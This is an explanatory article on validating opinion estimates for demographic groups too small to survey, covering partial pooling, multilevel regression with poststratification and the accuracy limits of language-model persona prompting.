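# Validating simulated opinions for demographic groups too small or rare to survey

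## What makes a group too small to survey

An opinion survey puts the same questions to a sample of people and uses their answers to estimate what a larger population thinks. A thousand or two well-chosen respondents are enough for a whole country, but people who use surveys often want the views of a narrower group, such as women aged 18 to 29 without a degree, or Black Republicans over 65. A group defined by a combination of traits is called a *cell*. The obvious estimate for a cell is the *direct estimate*, which is the average answer of its respondents, weighted to correct for kinds of people the sample has too many or too few of. Each added trait leaves fewer respondents to average, and surprisingly few traits are enough to leave none. Statistical models can still produce an estimate by using the answers of similar respondents, and language models can do so by answering the question in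 the role of a group member. Both methods will produce a number for almost any group, whether or not there are grounds to believe it.

### Running out of respondents

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly sends a new questionnaire, or "wave", to a standing panel of US adults called the American Trends Panel. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) sorted the panel's respondents by seven ordinary traits: age in 4 bands, gender in 2 values, race in 6, income in 5, party in 3, religion in 5 and education in 6. These traits can combine in 21,600 ways, each of which is called a cell. The largest of the 15 waves they used had 10,221 respondents and the smallest had 2,524. Even if every respondent in the largest wave fell into a different cell, more than half the cells would be empty.

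Real respondents are concentrated in certain combinations of traits, so other combinations become too small to survey much sooner than they would if respondents were spread evenly. Two traits are enough to make a group too small, as a single wave includes only roughly thirty Black Republicans. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured only groups with at least twenty respondents, which included 1,355 of the 2,885 ways to combine three of the seven traits.

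For a simple random sample of *n* people who split evenly on a yes-or-no question, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*), or about 98/√*n* percentage points. That gives 3 points for a sample of 1,000, 10 points for 100 and 18 points for 30. If 15 of the 30 Black Republicans favour a policy, support in the group could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Weighting usually widens the margin somewhat. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of *n*, cutting it from 18 points to 3 would take a panel more than thirty times the size.

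Simmons and Hare (2023), in *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, call this the sparse cell problem. The problem predates large language models. For Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign, the Simulmatics Corporation pooled opinion polls and divided the electorate into 480 voter types, including "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female".

Researchers can sometimes solve the problem by recruiting more members of the group, but this is slow and expensive. Simmons and Hare write that even high-quality telephone surveys routinely get response rates below 10%. Pew recruits by mail from a list of US home addresses, so a rare group makes up about as small a share of the replies as it does of the country's population.

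Cheaper "opt-in" panels, which anyone can join for a reward, have a problem that particularly affects small groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, some opt-in respondents rush through to collect the payment and tend to answer yes, and such polls have given wrong figures for rare characteristics such as military service or belonging to an Orthodox Christian church. If 10 people in a sample of 1,000 belong to a group and another 20 answer yes to everything, two thirds of the apparent members don't belong to it, and a bigger sample would not change that proportion.

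### Four kinds of cell

A cell can be short of respondents for quite different reasons, and what anyone can do about it depends on the reason.

The Black Republicans are a *thin cell*, meaning that the survey reached only a few of them. Their answers are informative, though the direct estimate is noisy. A method can use these answers, and a researcher can also withhold them from a method to test its estimates.

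Other cells have members in the population but none in the sample. Transport planners have thought a good deal about these cells because they build artificial populations of travellers from survey samples. *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (Garrido, Borysov and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three nested sets: every combination of traits one could write down, the combinations that occur in the population, and the combinations that occur in the sample. A combination that could have been sampled but was not is a *sampling zero*. For example, a cell that contains one adult in ten thousand has more than 25,000 people in the United States, but a random sample of 10,221 adults would include none of them about 36% of the time.

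Sampling zeros also occur among ordinary people. In *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis*, Kim and Bansal (2022) pooled South Korean travel surveys into a file of 1,066,319 people with 13 traits each, treated the file as a whole population, and drew a 5% sample from it. The full file contained 264,005 distinct combinations of traits, and the sample contained 30,837 (11.7%) of them. These were the more common combinations, but they accounted for only 56.4% of the people in the file. The other 43.6% had combinations that nobody in the sample shared, even though a 5% sample is very large by the standards of opinion research.

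An *uncovered cell* also has a count that is zero or misleading, but the cause is a data source that never included those people, rather than chance. Address-based recruitment, for example, leaves out people with no address. Sources of simulated people can also leave groups out. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, compared a Korean media survey with answers from language models that played characters from a ready-made set of personas. The survey's teenage cells covered ages 10 to 19, but the persona set had nobody under nineteen, so its "teenagers" were all nineteen, an age that makes up only 15.5% of the real cell. The simulated figures missed the real nineteen-year-olds by 7.5 points on average and the real teenage cells by 11.8. Because the survey had only 75 nineteen-year-olds, it is more certain that the first gap is smaller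 than how large either gap is. Adding more personas from the same set would not have helped, but checking their ages would have revealed the problem before the simulation was run. Coverage depends on the source as well as the cell, since the survey includes Korean fourteen-year-olds and the persona set does not.

Finally, some cells have no members at all. These are called *structural zeros*. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) gives the example of a three-year-old at secondary school. Such a cell has no opinion for an estimate to match, but a regression will still predict one and a language model will still answer in character. Garrido and colleagues point out that analysts sometimes call a combination impossible when it is only very unlikely, as when a model assumes that no child under 15 has an income, although some do.

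A sampling zero, an uncovered cell and a structural zero can look identical in the survey data. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as a census table or documentation of how respondents were recruited.

### What the estimate is of, and how to score it

The goal is to estimate the share of a group's members who give a particular answer, or the full distribution of their answers. Guessing each member's answer as accurately as possible can still get this distribution wrong. Among Pew panel respondents who earned $100,000 or more, 12% said they worry "a lot" about paying their bills, 43% said "a little" and 45% said "not at all". If all one knows about a person is that they belong to this group, the best guess at their answer is "not at all". Making that guess for everyone would be right more often than any other fixed guess, but it would badly misrepresent the group, since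 it puts the share who don't worry at 100% instead of 45%.

We can use the same question to define the measures of error. We assume that the survey's figures are exactly right, so the true share of high earners answering "not at all" is 45%, and that we run two methods repeatedly on fresh samples. The first estimates the share directly from 30 high earners. The second uses the answers of the whole population, of whom only 26% answer "not at all", and its estimates average 39%.

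*Bias* is the average estimate minus the truth, which is zero for the direct estimate and −6 points for the second method. *Variance* measures how much the estimates scatter from one sample to the next, and its square root is the standard deviation. The standard deviation is about 9 points for the direct estimate, and we can assume it is 2 for the second method. *Mean squared error* is the average of the squared misses, and it equals the squared bias plus the variance. It is about 82 for the direct estimate and 36 + 4 = 40 for the second method, so the second method is better despite its bias. With 100 high earners instead of 30, the direct estimate's mean squared error drops to about 25, and it becomes the better method unless the second method's bias has also shrunk. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, a tutorial for statisticians, advises testing over a range of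 sample sizes because the ranking of methods can change.

*Coverage* is how often an interval contains the truth, which should be 95% of the time for 95% intervals. The borrowing method does much worse on this measure. Its estimate is typically 6 points too low. If its interval reflects only its scatter, it extends about 4 points either side of that estimate and contains the true 45% only about 15% of the time. Adding data to a method with a fixed bias lowers coverage further, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. A method can therefore have the smaller error and still badly mislead people about how large that error might be.

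For a whole distribution of answers, the usual measure is *total variation distance*, the share of a group that would have to change their answers for one distribution to match the other. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares choosing each option. On the bills question, the whole population answered 34%, 40% and 26%, while high earners answered 12%, 43% and 45%. The differences are 22, 3 and 19 points, so the distance is 22%. Someone who used the national figures for high earners would be nearly right about "a little" and badly wrong about the other two answers. On a yes-or-no question, the distance is the absolute error in the share answering yes.

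### Two ways to fill in the answer

Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades under the name *small-area estimation*, which covers small groups as well as small places. The usual approach is *partial pooling*. An analyst uses all the respondents to model how answers vary with age, party, religion and other traits, then predicts each cell's answer from its traits. If a cell has respondents, its estimate falls between their average and the prediction, and is closer to the prediction when there are few of them. If it has none, its estimate is the prediction alone. The best-known version, multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), then averages the cell estimates, weighted by each cell's known population size. The estimates are based entirely on real people's answers, though for a sampling zero none of those people belonged to the group. Partial pooling can also make a cell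 with unusual opinions look typical.

In *persona prompting*, a researcher describes a person's traits to a language model and asks it to answer the survey question as that person. One set of such answers is a *simulated respondent*, and the practice is also called "silicon sampling". Rennard and Xypolopoulos used a variant in which the model divides 1,000 hypothetical members of the group among the answer options. The answers draw on what the model learned in training, so the method needs no real respondents. The number of simulated respondents is therefore almost meaningless as a sign of quality. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, point out that repeated generation estimates the model's own pattern of answers more precisely but does not reduce the gap between that pattern and real people's answers. A thousand simulated Black Republicans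 may give a margin of error of 3 points around the model's average, but the real group's average could be far outside that margin.

### Why people want simulation, and why pollsters object

Simulating small groups is attractive because surveying them is expensive. An article in The Conway Daily Sun mentions a survey provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Based on Pew's survey waves, a general sample of that size would include between three and a dozen Black Republicans. A language model can simulate answers from a thousand of them the same day, for the cost of some computing time. The saving is greatest for the groups that are hardest to reach, whose views often go unreported for that reason. Investors are also interested. The poll aggregator 50+1 reports that a company called Simile raised $100 million to build systems that predict human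 behaviour.

50+1 mentioned this while explaining why it will not use any poll that contains AI-generated respondents. Part of the objection is the principle that a poll lets people be heard, which doesn't happen when a model answers for them. Courtney Kennedy, who leads survey methods at Pew Research Center, grants that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately but holds that pollsters should still ask real people. The American Association for Public Opinion Research takes a similar position in its June 2026 code of ethics (AAPOR, 2026), which does not count generated responses as research "participants" and reserves the words "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from humans.

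No accuracy score could resolve this kind of objection. The objection also applies to some extent to partial pooling, at least for a cell where nobody was interviewed, although the pooled estimate is based on people who agreed to give their views.

The other part of the objection is about accuracy, which evidence can settle. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a report on Pew's own experiments, found simulated surveys especially prone to error for Republicans and for Black adults, which suggests they may also do poorly for Black Republicans. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which simulated samples came within four points of the human figures for the public as a whole, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has an interest in that result. The 30-point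 error should also be discounted somewhat because the human figures are themselves unreliable for the smallest subgroups. With a benchmark of thirty people, even a perfect method would appear to be off by ten points or more over a quarter of the time.

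## Estimating a small group from real respondents

The standard formula for partial pooling comes from a 1970s American programme that shared federal revenue with local governments. Congress directed the Census Bureau to estimate income per person for every one of them, down to villages. The 1970 census had asked only a fifth of the population about income, so a village of 400 people supplied about 80 answers. In *The Area-Level Model*, a retrospective talk, Fay (2024) recalls that the bureau had been using the county's average instead of the sample for places with fewer than 500 people.

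In 1979, Fay and his colleague Roger Herriot published a method that combined each place's own sample figure with a prediction from a regression on tax returns, housing values and the county's income. The combined figures had a smaller average error than either the sample figures or the county averages, and the bureau adopted them for places of under 1,000 people. *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026) still counts the Fay-Herriot model among the most widely used of its kind. *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021) notes that the US government's county poverty estimates rely on it.

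### Combining thirty respondents with a prediction

The model treats a cell's direct estimate as the true value plus sampling error. It treats the true value, in turn, as the regression's prediction plus a departure peculiar to that cell. Write ψ for the variance of the sampling error, which is large when respondents are few, and σ² for the variance of the departures across all cells. The best estimate is then

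estimate = γ × direct estimate + (1 − γ) × prediction, with γ = σ² / (σ² + ψ).

Suppose that 62% of a cell's 30 respondents, after weighting, favour a policy, and that the regression predicts 48%. The sampling variance is about 0.62 × 0.38 / 30 = 0.00785, so the standard deviation is 8.9 points. If cells typically differ from their predictions by 5 points, σ² is 0.05² = 0.0025. The weight on the direct estimate is then 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.00785) = 0.24, and the combined estimate is 0.24 × 62 + 0.76 × 48, or a little over 51%. This is about 3 points above the prediction, while the direct estimate is 14 points above it.

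The same cell with other numbers of respondents, all still averaging 62%, would come out like this:

| Respondents | Weight on direct estimate | Estimate | Standard error of direct estimate | Standard error of combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48% | none | 5.0 points |
| 30 | 0.24 | 51% | 8.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 94 | 0.50 | 55% | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 300 | 0.76 | 59% | 2.8 points | 2.4 points |
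| 1,000 | 0.91 | 61% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |

With 30 respondents, combining the direct estimate with the regression prediction halves the direct estimate's error, but most of that gain comes from the regression. The prediction alone has an error of 5.0 points, and adding the respondents reduces it only to 4.4. These figures also assume that the regression coefficients and both variances are known exactly, when in practice they must be estimated.

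The analyst has to estimate σ² from the data. Direct estimates scatter around their predictions because of both sampling error and real differences between cells, so the scatter beyond what sampling error explains measures the real differences. *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012) gives the equation Fay and Herriot solved, which sets σ² so that the squared gaps between direct estimates and predictions, each divided by σ² + ψ for its cell, add up to the number of cells minus the number of regression coefficients.

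γ therefore depends on how unusual cells are in general, not on how unusual this one is. If the cell's true share were 68%, 20 points above its prediction, γ would still be 0.24. The estimate would average about 53% over repeated samples, 15 points too low. Partial pooling gives the lowest average error over many cells, but it doesn't guarantee the lowest error for any particular cell.

The formula treats the sampling variance ψ as known, but *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) points out that in practice it is another noisy estimate. This causes problems in very small cells. If a cell has five respondents and all five say yes, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is zero, so their weight becomes 1 and the estimate becomes 100%. The usual fix is to smooth the variances across cells before fitting the model. Here one could instead use the predicted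 48% as *p* in the variance formula. The five respondents would then get a weight of 0.05, and the estimate would be about 50%.

### Modelling individual answers

Fay-Herriot starts from the average answer in each cell, but when a survey has thousands of possible cells and most contain one respondent or none, few of those averages are usable. *Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) modelled the individual answers instead, and this method became MRP.

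A simple version of the "multilevel regression" part, for Black Republicans over 65, is

logit(share) = β₀ + α(over 65) + α(Black) + α(Republican).

The logit of a share *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds, and using it keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%. The constant β₀ sets the general level, and each α shifts it for one trait. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, set out the standard assumption that, within each trait, these shifts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that the model estimates. The shift for a category with thousands of respondents stays close to what its own answers imply, while the shift for a category with a handful is pulled toward zero, or toward the value that other predictors in the regression suggest for it. This is the same compromise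 as in Fay-Herriot, applied to traits instead of whole cells.

The "poststratification" part takes cell sizes from a population table and computes a group's weighted average, which is the sum of (cell size × predicted share) over the group's cells, divided by the sum of their sizes. A typical model of American state opinion crosses two sexes, two ethnic categories, four age bands, four education levels and 51 states (counting the District of Columbia). This makes 3,264 cells, and the estimate for Ohio is a weighted average of 64 of them. If a model splits Black Republicans over 65 by education, and predicts a share of 40% for the 70% without a degree and 50% for the 30% with one, the group's estimate is 43%.

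When the group of interest is a single cell in the model, the second step does not change the estimate. The targets in Kim's Korean media survey were cells of this kind, fourteen combinations of sex and age band, so the estimates came from the regression alone. With 100 respondents, the regression was about as accurate as direct estimates from roughly 400. It was also more accurate than language-model respondents used on their own.

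*Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) tested MRP on polls from before the 1988 and 1992 presidential elections by comparing its state estimates with the results. MRP did better than the models political scientists more commonly used. Park, Gelman and Bafumi expected its main use to be estimating state opinion on issues, where there is no election result to compare with. Elections are a good test of state estimates, but no election counts the votes of Black Republicans over 65 separately, so the test is weaker evidence of how well MRP works for them.

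### What the model returns for an empty cell

When a group has no respondents, the weight γ is zero and the estimate is only the model's prediction. *Estimating the prevalence of anemia rates among children under five* (2022), a study of districts in Peru, states this explicitly. In MRP, that prediction is usually additive. *Multilevel regression and poststratification*, part of the documentation for the statistical program Stan, describes the models as a sum of intercepts that vary by demographic feature.

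Suppose 40% of the whole population favours a policy, as do 60% of people with one trait and 25% of people with another. No respondent has both traits. Support is 20 percentage points above the population figure among people with the first trait and 15 points below it among people with the second, so the additive prediction on the probability scale for people with both is 40 + 20 − 15 = 45%.

MRP adds the shifts on the logit scale, which is the same as multiplying odds. The population's odds of favouring the policy are 40 to 60, or 0.667. The odds are 1.5 among people with the first trait, 2.25 times as high as the population's, and 0.333 among people with the second, half as high as the population's. For people with both traits, the predicted odds are 0.667 × 2.25 × 0.5 = 0.75, or a share of about 43%.

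The two-point difference hardly matters here, but the two scales can give very different estimates near the extremes. If the two traits had shares of 15% and 10%, adding the percentage-point differences would give 40 − 25 − 30 = −15%, while the logit version gives about 3%. The choice of scale also determines what counts as an interaction, meaning an extra effect of having both traits together. A cell whose true share was 45% would show no interaction on the probability scale and a small positive one on the logit scale.

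This arithmetic also assumes that the two traits are unrelated. Older Americans are more often Republican, so some of the difference between older people and the population reflects party. Adding the raw shift for age to the raw shift for party would count that part twice. A regression avoids this by estimating each shift with the other traits held fixed, so its additive prediction can differ from the one above.

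An analyst can include interactions in the model and estimate some of them even when the cell is empty. If nobody in the sample is a Black Republican over 65 but a few dozen are younger Black Republicans, their answers can help estimate a race-by-party term. Suppose this term were +0.5 on the logit scale. In the example above, with the two traits now standing for race and party, the prediction would rise from 43% to 55%. The model then assumes that the interaction is the same for older Black Republicans as for younger ones.

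By contrast, only respondents in the cell can inform a term for the full combination of race, party and age, so the best guess for an empty cell's term stays at zero. Including the term is still worthwhile because it widens the interval to reflect this uncertainty. If such terms have a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logit scale in the cells that do have respondents, the empty cell's term could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.6 to +0.6. Around a prediction of 43%, that alone gives an interval from 29% to 57%. A model without the term gives the same 43% with a much narrower interval that the data don't justify.

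### How often traits simply add up

Health inequality researchers who study whether combinations of identities have effects of their own usually use multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). They sort people into groups by crossing traits such as sex, ethnicity, education and income, then fit a partial-pooling model with a separate departure for each group and no other predictors. The variance of the departures measures how much the groups differ. The researchers then add the separate effects of each trait and see how much of the variance is left. If it falls from 0.20 to 0.02, additive effects account for 90% of the differences between groups, and interactions can account for at most the other 10%.

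Studies of this kind have usually found that additive effects account for most of the differences. This is encouraging for anyone estimating an empty cell, because additive effects can be estimated from other people's answers.

A leftover variance of 0.02 on the logit scale is less encouraging in percentage points. It is a standard deviation of 0.14, or about 3.5 points for a share near 50%. Additive predictions would miss a typical group by 3 or 4 points and about one group in twenty by 7 or more, even if every additive effect were known exactly. Like any partial-pooling model, MAIHDA also pulls small groups' departures from the additive prediction toward zero, so it can correctly estimate that interactions are small overall while missing a large one in a group with a dozen members in the sample.

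There is also reason to expect more interaction in political opinion than in blood pressure, because people choose their party. Those who choose a party that most people like them reject may have unusual reasons for doing so, and the Black Republicans in a survey are not a random sample of Black adults. I would not apply a figure of 90% from health to opinion without checking it on the question at hand.

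### Choosing what goes into the model

A state-level model can include facts about each state, such as its vote in the last presidential election, as well as the traits of its respondents. These facts help most in states with few respondents. In a post by Gelman (2013), *Mister P*, Jeff Lax and Justin Phillips, two political scientists who work on MRP, recommended one substantive predictor for each state and found that a second was unlikely to help. Analysts who follow their recommendations should expect a median error across states of about 2.7 points, and probably between 1.4 and 5.0.

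Lax and Phillips also advised that interactions between individual traits were unnecessary, and that four-way interactions did nothing in small samples. Yair Ghitza, who had developed MRP models with many interactions with Andrew Gelman, replied in the same post that this holds for whole states but not for subgroups within them. If a model without interactions overestimates older Black Republicans and underestimates younger ones, the errors largely cancel in the state total, but the estimate for the older group has the full error. Interactions are therefore worth including when estimating small demographic cells.

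The seven traits in the Pew data have 31 categories in total, so a model could include interactions for 405 pairs and the 2,885 three-way combinations mentioned earlier. Ordinary regression could not estimate so many terms from a few thousand respondents. Partial pooling can, because it gives each family of terms, such as all the race-by-party terms, its own variance. If there is little evidence that the terms in a family vary, the model shrinks them almost to zero.

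Several papers had suggested that machine learning would handle this complexity better than multilevel models. In *Re-Evaluating Machine Learning for MRP*, Goplerud (2024) objected that such comparisons often used multilevel models without the interactions. When he added the interactions, the multilevel models nearly matched or outperformed the machine-learning methods.

Estimates can also make use of a trait's natural order, such as that of age. The standard model treats age bands as unrelated categories, so it pulls the estimate for a band with few respondents toward the average of all ages. Gao and colleagues instead pulled each band's estimate toward its neighbour's. Their simulations varied how over- or under-represented people aged 61 to 80 were, and whether support rose with age, peaked in middle age or dipped there. The version that tied neighbouring bands most tightly, called a random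 walk, had the lowest bias.

For example, suppose that the survey has no respondents in the oldest age band, that support rises steadily with age, and that the shift for people aged 55 to 64 is +0.6 on the logit scale. The standard model gives people aged 65 and over a shift of zero, as if they were average. A random walk gives them +0.6, the same as the band below. If the true shift is +0.8, both are too low, but the random walk is much closer. The random walk would make the estimate worse if opinion changed abruptly at 65, as it might on a question about pensions, and it doesn't help with traits that have no order, such as religion.

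Finally, an analyst can use totals known from outside the survey. If a model puts a party's vote in a county at 52% and the official result was 48%, the analyst can shift every cell's logit in that county by the same constant, here about −0.16, so that the total matches. The error can also help correct other questions, because a poll that overstates one party's vote probably overstates support for its policies too. If county-level departures on the vote and on a minimum-wage question have a correlation of 0.8 and the same spread, the wage question gets 0.8 of the shift, which lowers an estimate of 60% support to 57%.

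In a test on polls from before Michigan's 2022 election, using the result for governor to correct estimates for two other contests cut their county-level error by about two thirds. However, the correction is the same for every cell in a county. If the poll was wrong only about older Republicans, the correction still shifts the estimates for everyone, which can make some cells less accurate while improving the total.

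### When the predictors are weak

Buttice and Highton (2013), in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, showed how much MRP depends on good predictors. They took 89 policy questions, each with at least 25,000 respondents, and treated those respondents as the whole population. For each question they drew 200 samples of 1,500 people, estimated opinion in every state with MRP, and compared the estimates with the full data. Averaged over the samples, the correlation between estimated and true state opinion ranged from 0.09 to 0.91 across questions, with a median of 0.56.

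The same model was used for every question, with presidential vote and the share of religious conservatives as state-level predictors. It worked well for the cultural questions (abortion, gay rights and stem-cell research), where correlations averaged 0.81, and much less well for the others, where they averaged 0.51. The two predictors explained 63% of the differences between states on the cultural questions but only 31% on the rest. States also differed more on the cultural questions, relative to the disagreement within each state.

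Buttice and Highton separated these two causes with simulated data. When the state-level predictor was weak and states differed little, the correlation averaged 0.17. A strong predictor alone raised it to 0.66, larger differences between states alone raised it to 0.61, and both together raised it to 0.87. The intervals did not improve along with the correlation. In the simulations with the highest correlation, intervals meant to contain the truth 90% of the time did so only 79% of the time.

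Increasing the sample from 1,500 to 3,000 respondents made hardly any difference, but increasing it to 10,000 raised the average correlation on the real questions from 0.58 to 0.75. Where MRP did badly, the direct estimate tended to do even worse.

Lax, Phillips and Ghitza thought the results understated MRP's accuracy because the "true" values were noisy, coming from ten or fewer respondents in the smallest places. Lax and Phillips estimated that correlations with actual opinion would be about a third higher. Ghitza reran the analysis with better population figures, used MRP estimates from the full data as the true values, and got correlations about 40% higher on average. This choice of true values might seem to favour MRP, but he argued that using MRP in this way does little more than weight the responses.

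The correction is fair, but it doesn't help someone with a single survey. In a follow-up post by Gelman (2013), Buttice and Highton reported that they had found no consistently effective way to judge the predictors without knowing the true values. Lax and Phillips agreed that the variation was real and that analysts often couldn't see it, but they were more confident that a careful researcher could find a good predictor.

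Every state has an official election result, which is easy to obtain and accurately predicts its opinion on many issues, but small demographic groups have no such result. For Black Republicans over 65, the nearest equivalent is an earlier survey, whose researchers will have had the same difficulty finding them. Pooling several waves of a standing panel such as Pew's helps less than the total number of responses suggests, because many of the same people answer each time.

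### Missing population tables and unrepresentative samples

Poststratification needs the number of people in each combination of traits, and the US census does not ask about party or religion. It can supply the number of Black adults over 65 in each state by education, but not how many of them are Republicans. The missing counts matter only if the group's estimate averages over several cells in the model rather than coming from a single cell. Suppose the model predicts 40% for group members without a degree and 55% for those with one. The group's estimate is 43% if a fifth of them have degrees and 46% if two fifths do.

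An analyst can estimate the missing proportions from the survey itself, but the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) warns that nonresponse could make these estimates unreliable. If graduates answer surveys more readily, the survey will overrepresent them in this group too. *Embedded Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2022) presents a version of MRP for incomplete population information.

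Another approach is to build a synthetic table. *Accurate Local-Level Estimation of U.S. Public Opinion* (Morris, 2026) describes a system that starts from census data and adds traits such as turnout. Morris tested whether the system could recover election results it had not used. This is a sensible test of the geography, but a table can reproduce a district's vote and still have the wrong number of Black Republicans over 65.

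MRP also assumes that the respondents in each cell resemble the cell's other members. Suppose one in ten members of a cell answers surveys, and 60% of those who answer favour a policy, compared with 45% of those who don't. The true share is 46.5%, but a larger sample brings the estimate closer to 60%. Partial pooling doesn't correct this bias if people who answer surveys differ from others in the same way across all the cells.

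Kim's data give some idea of how much answers can vary within a cell. His MRP model used unweighted answers, as if everyone in a cell were interchangeable. The survey's weighted and unweighted shares for the same cell differed by 2.0 points on average and by 13.3 points at most.

The main defence is to add variables that predict both opinion and willingness to respond. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* describes an earlier study in which the choice of adjustment variables mattered most, and a set that included political variables gave more accurate results than demographics alone. But the census lacks political variables, so adding them makes the problem with population tables worse.

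The way a poll selects people can make estimates less accurate even if everyone responds. Some polls save on travel by interviewing clusters of people in a limited number of areas. Such a sample may represent the country well even if all the respondents from one state come from a few places. *Improving subnational opinion estimation from cluster-sampled polls* (Auslen, 2024) reports that MRP is generally less accurate with these polls.

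### Estimates that look too much alike

Even when every assumption holds, partial pooling makes cells look more similar than they are. In the worked case, the true shares differ from their predictions with a standard deviation of 5 points, but with 30 respondents in each cell, the estimates differ from those predictions with a standard deviation of only √0.24 × 5, or about 2.5 points. Lax and Phillips found a smaller effect in state estimates from samples of 1,000, where the standard deviation of the estimates across states was about 0.78 times the true one.

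The estimates vary less than the true values, which matters whenever someone uses them to describe differences between groups. If many cells each had a prediction of 48% and 30 respondents, about 16% of them would truly have support above 53%, but only about 2% of the estimates would be that high. A reader who counted the estimates would conclude that such support was very rare. The estimates keep 49% of the true spread around the predictions with 30 respondents per cell, and 87% with 300. Small groups can therefore look more conventional than large ones just because they are small.

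A remedy called *constrained Bayes* moves the estimates farther from their predictions until their spread matches the estimated spread of the true values. When all cells have the same sampling variance, this amounts to replacing the weight γ with its square root. The weight in the worked case then rises from 0.24 to 0.49, and the estimate rises from 51% to 55%.

Stretching the estimates raises the typical error for cells of 30 from 4.4 points to 5.0, which is no better than ignoring the respondents and using the regression alone. The ordinary estimate is therefore preferable for getting the most accurate figure for one cell. The stretched estimates are better for counting the cells above a threshold or measuring how much groups differ, although they may put the wrong cells above the threshold.

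Constrained Bayes does not change the estimate for an empty cell. The method stretches the difference between a cell's estimate and its prediction, and for an empty cell that difference is zero. Two empty cells with the same prediction will therefore have the same estimate, however much opinion differs between them.

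## Estimating the same group by prompting a language model

Persona prompting needs no real answers to a survey question because the language model draws on its training data, which includes political arguments, memoirs, news reports and published polls. The researcher must choose which traits to state, where to get the rest of each persona, how to extract the answer, how many times to ask and which model to use, and each choice can change the estimate.

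### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. For each respondent in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters, they wrote a first-person "backstory" listing the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party and other traits. They then added the words "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded how likely GPT-3 was to continue with each candidate's name.

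When the more likely name was counted as the persona's vote, it matched the respondent's reported vote in 85% of cases for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020. Party affiliation alone could explain much of this accuracy. The match was 97% for strong partisans in all three years. For independents who leaned toward neither party, it was 59%, 62% and 53%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

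Argyle and colleagues coined the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a model mirror those in human groups. They assumed that a model contains many distributions of opinion, and that prompting it with the right description brings out the distribution of a particular group. They expected this to work for combinations of traits, such as Black immigrants, but their main results on voting cover one trait at a time.

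They also gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers and had it supply the twelfth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations between answers were on average 0.026 weaker in the simulated data than in the real data. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel in that average, so individual associations could be further off.

Copying backstories from real respondents requires having already surveyed them. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, removed this requirement by drawing each trait at random from its overall distribution in the group. They created 5,441 personas with eight traits each, asked GPT-3.5 how each would vote in 2020, and repeated the whole process ten times. Biden's share ranged from 56.6% to 58.0%, compared with 58.9% among the real respondents. Personas copied from those respondents gave a slightly less accurate estimate of 55.6%.

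This is surprising because drawing each trait separately ignores how traits go together. If 40% of a group are Republicans and 40% are conservatives, separate draws make 16% of the personas conservative Republicans, even if the real figure is 35%. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the personas or the model's answers for them are right.

The method did much worse on ten other political questions. Sun and colleagues measured the mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence averaged about 0.25 for White respondents and 0.63 for Black respondents. If a group were evenly split on a yes-or-no question, a divergence of 0.63 would mean the method predicted that more than 90% of the group gave the same answer.

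Much newer models have not solved the problem. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since updated with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, tested predictions of how 1,052 Americans answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS). Given only demographic traits, the model got 60.4% right, while predicting the most common answer for everyone would have got 59.3% right.

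### What takes the place of a sample

Silicon sampling averages predictions the way poststratification does. The researcher supplies the share of the group with each backstory, and the language model makes the predictions that a regression makes in MRP.

Using accurate demographic shares to weight a language model's predictions cannot correct errors in the predictions themselves. Suppose 70% of a group have no degree and the group's true support is 43%. If the model predicts 60% support among people without a degree and 65% among those with one, the weighted estimate is 61.5%, even though the education shares are correct.

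Instead of MRP's assumptions about its respondents and regression, persona prompting assumes that the training text encodes how traits combine and that a short description is enough to retrieve that information. But the people who wrote the text are not a random sample of a known population, so there are no selection probabilities to correct for and no formula for the error. Most online text doesn't include its writer's age, race or party.

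An accurate answer could still come from *inference*, if the model combines what the text shows about older people, Black Americans and Republicans. It could also come from *memory* of a published poll, or from a *stereotype* of how people in a party think. Memory and stereotype are less useful for a group that nobody has surveyed, because there is no published figure to recall, and a party stereotype would give Black Republicans over 65 the views of Republicans in general, or an exaggerated version of them.

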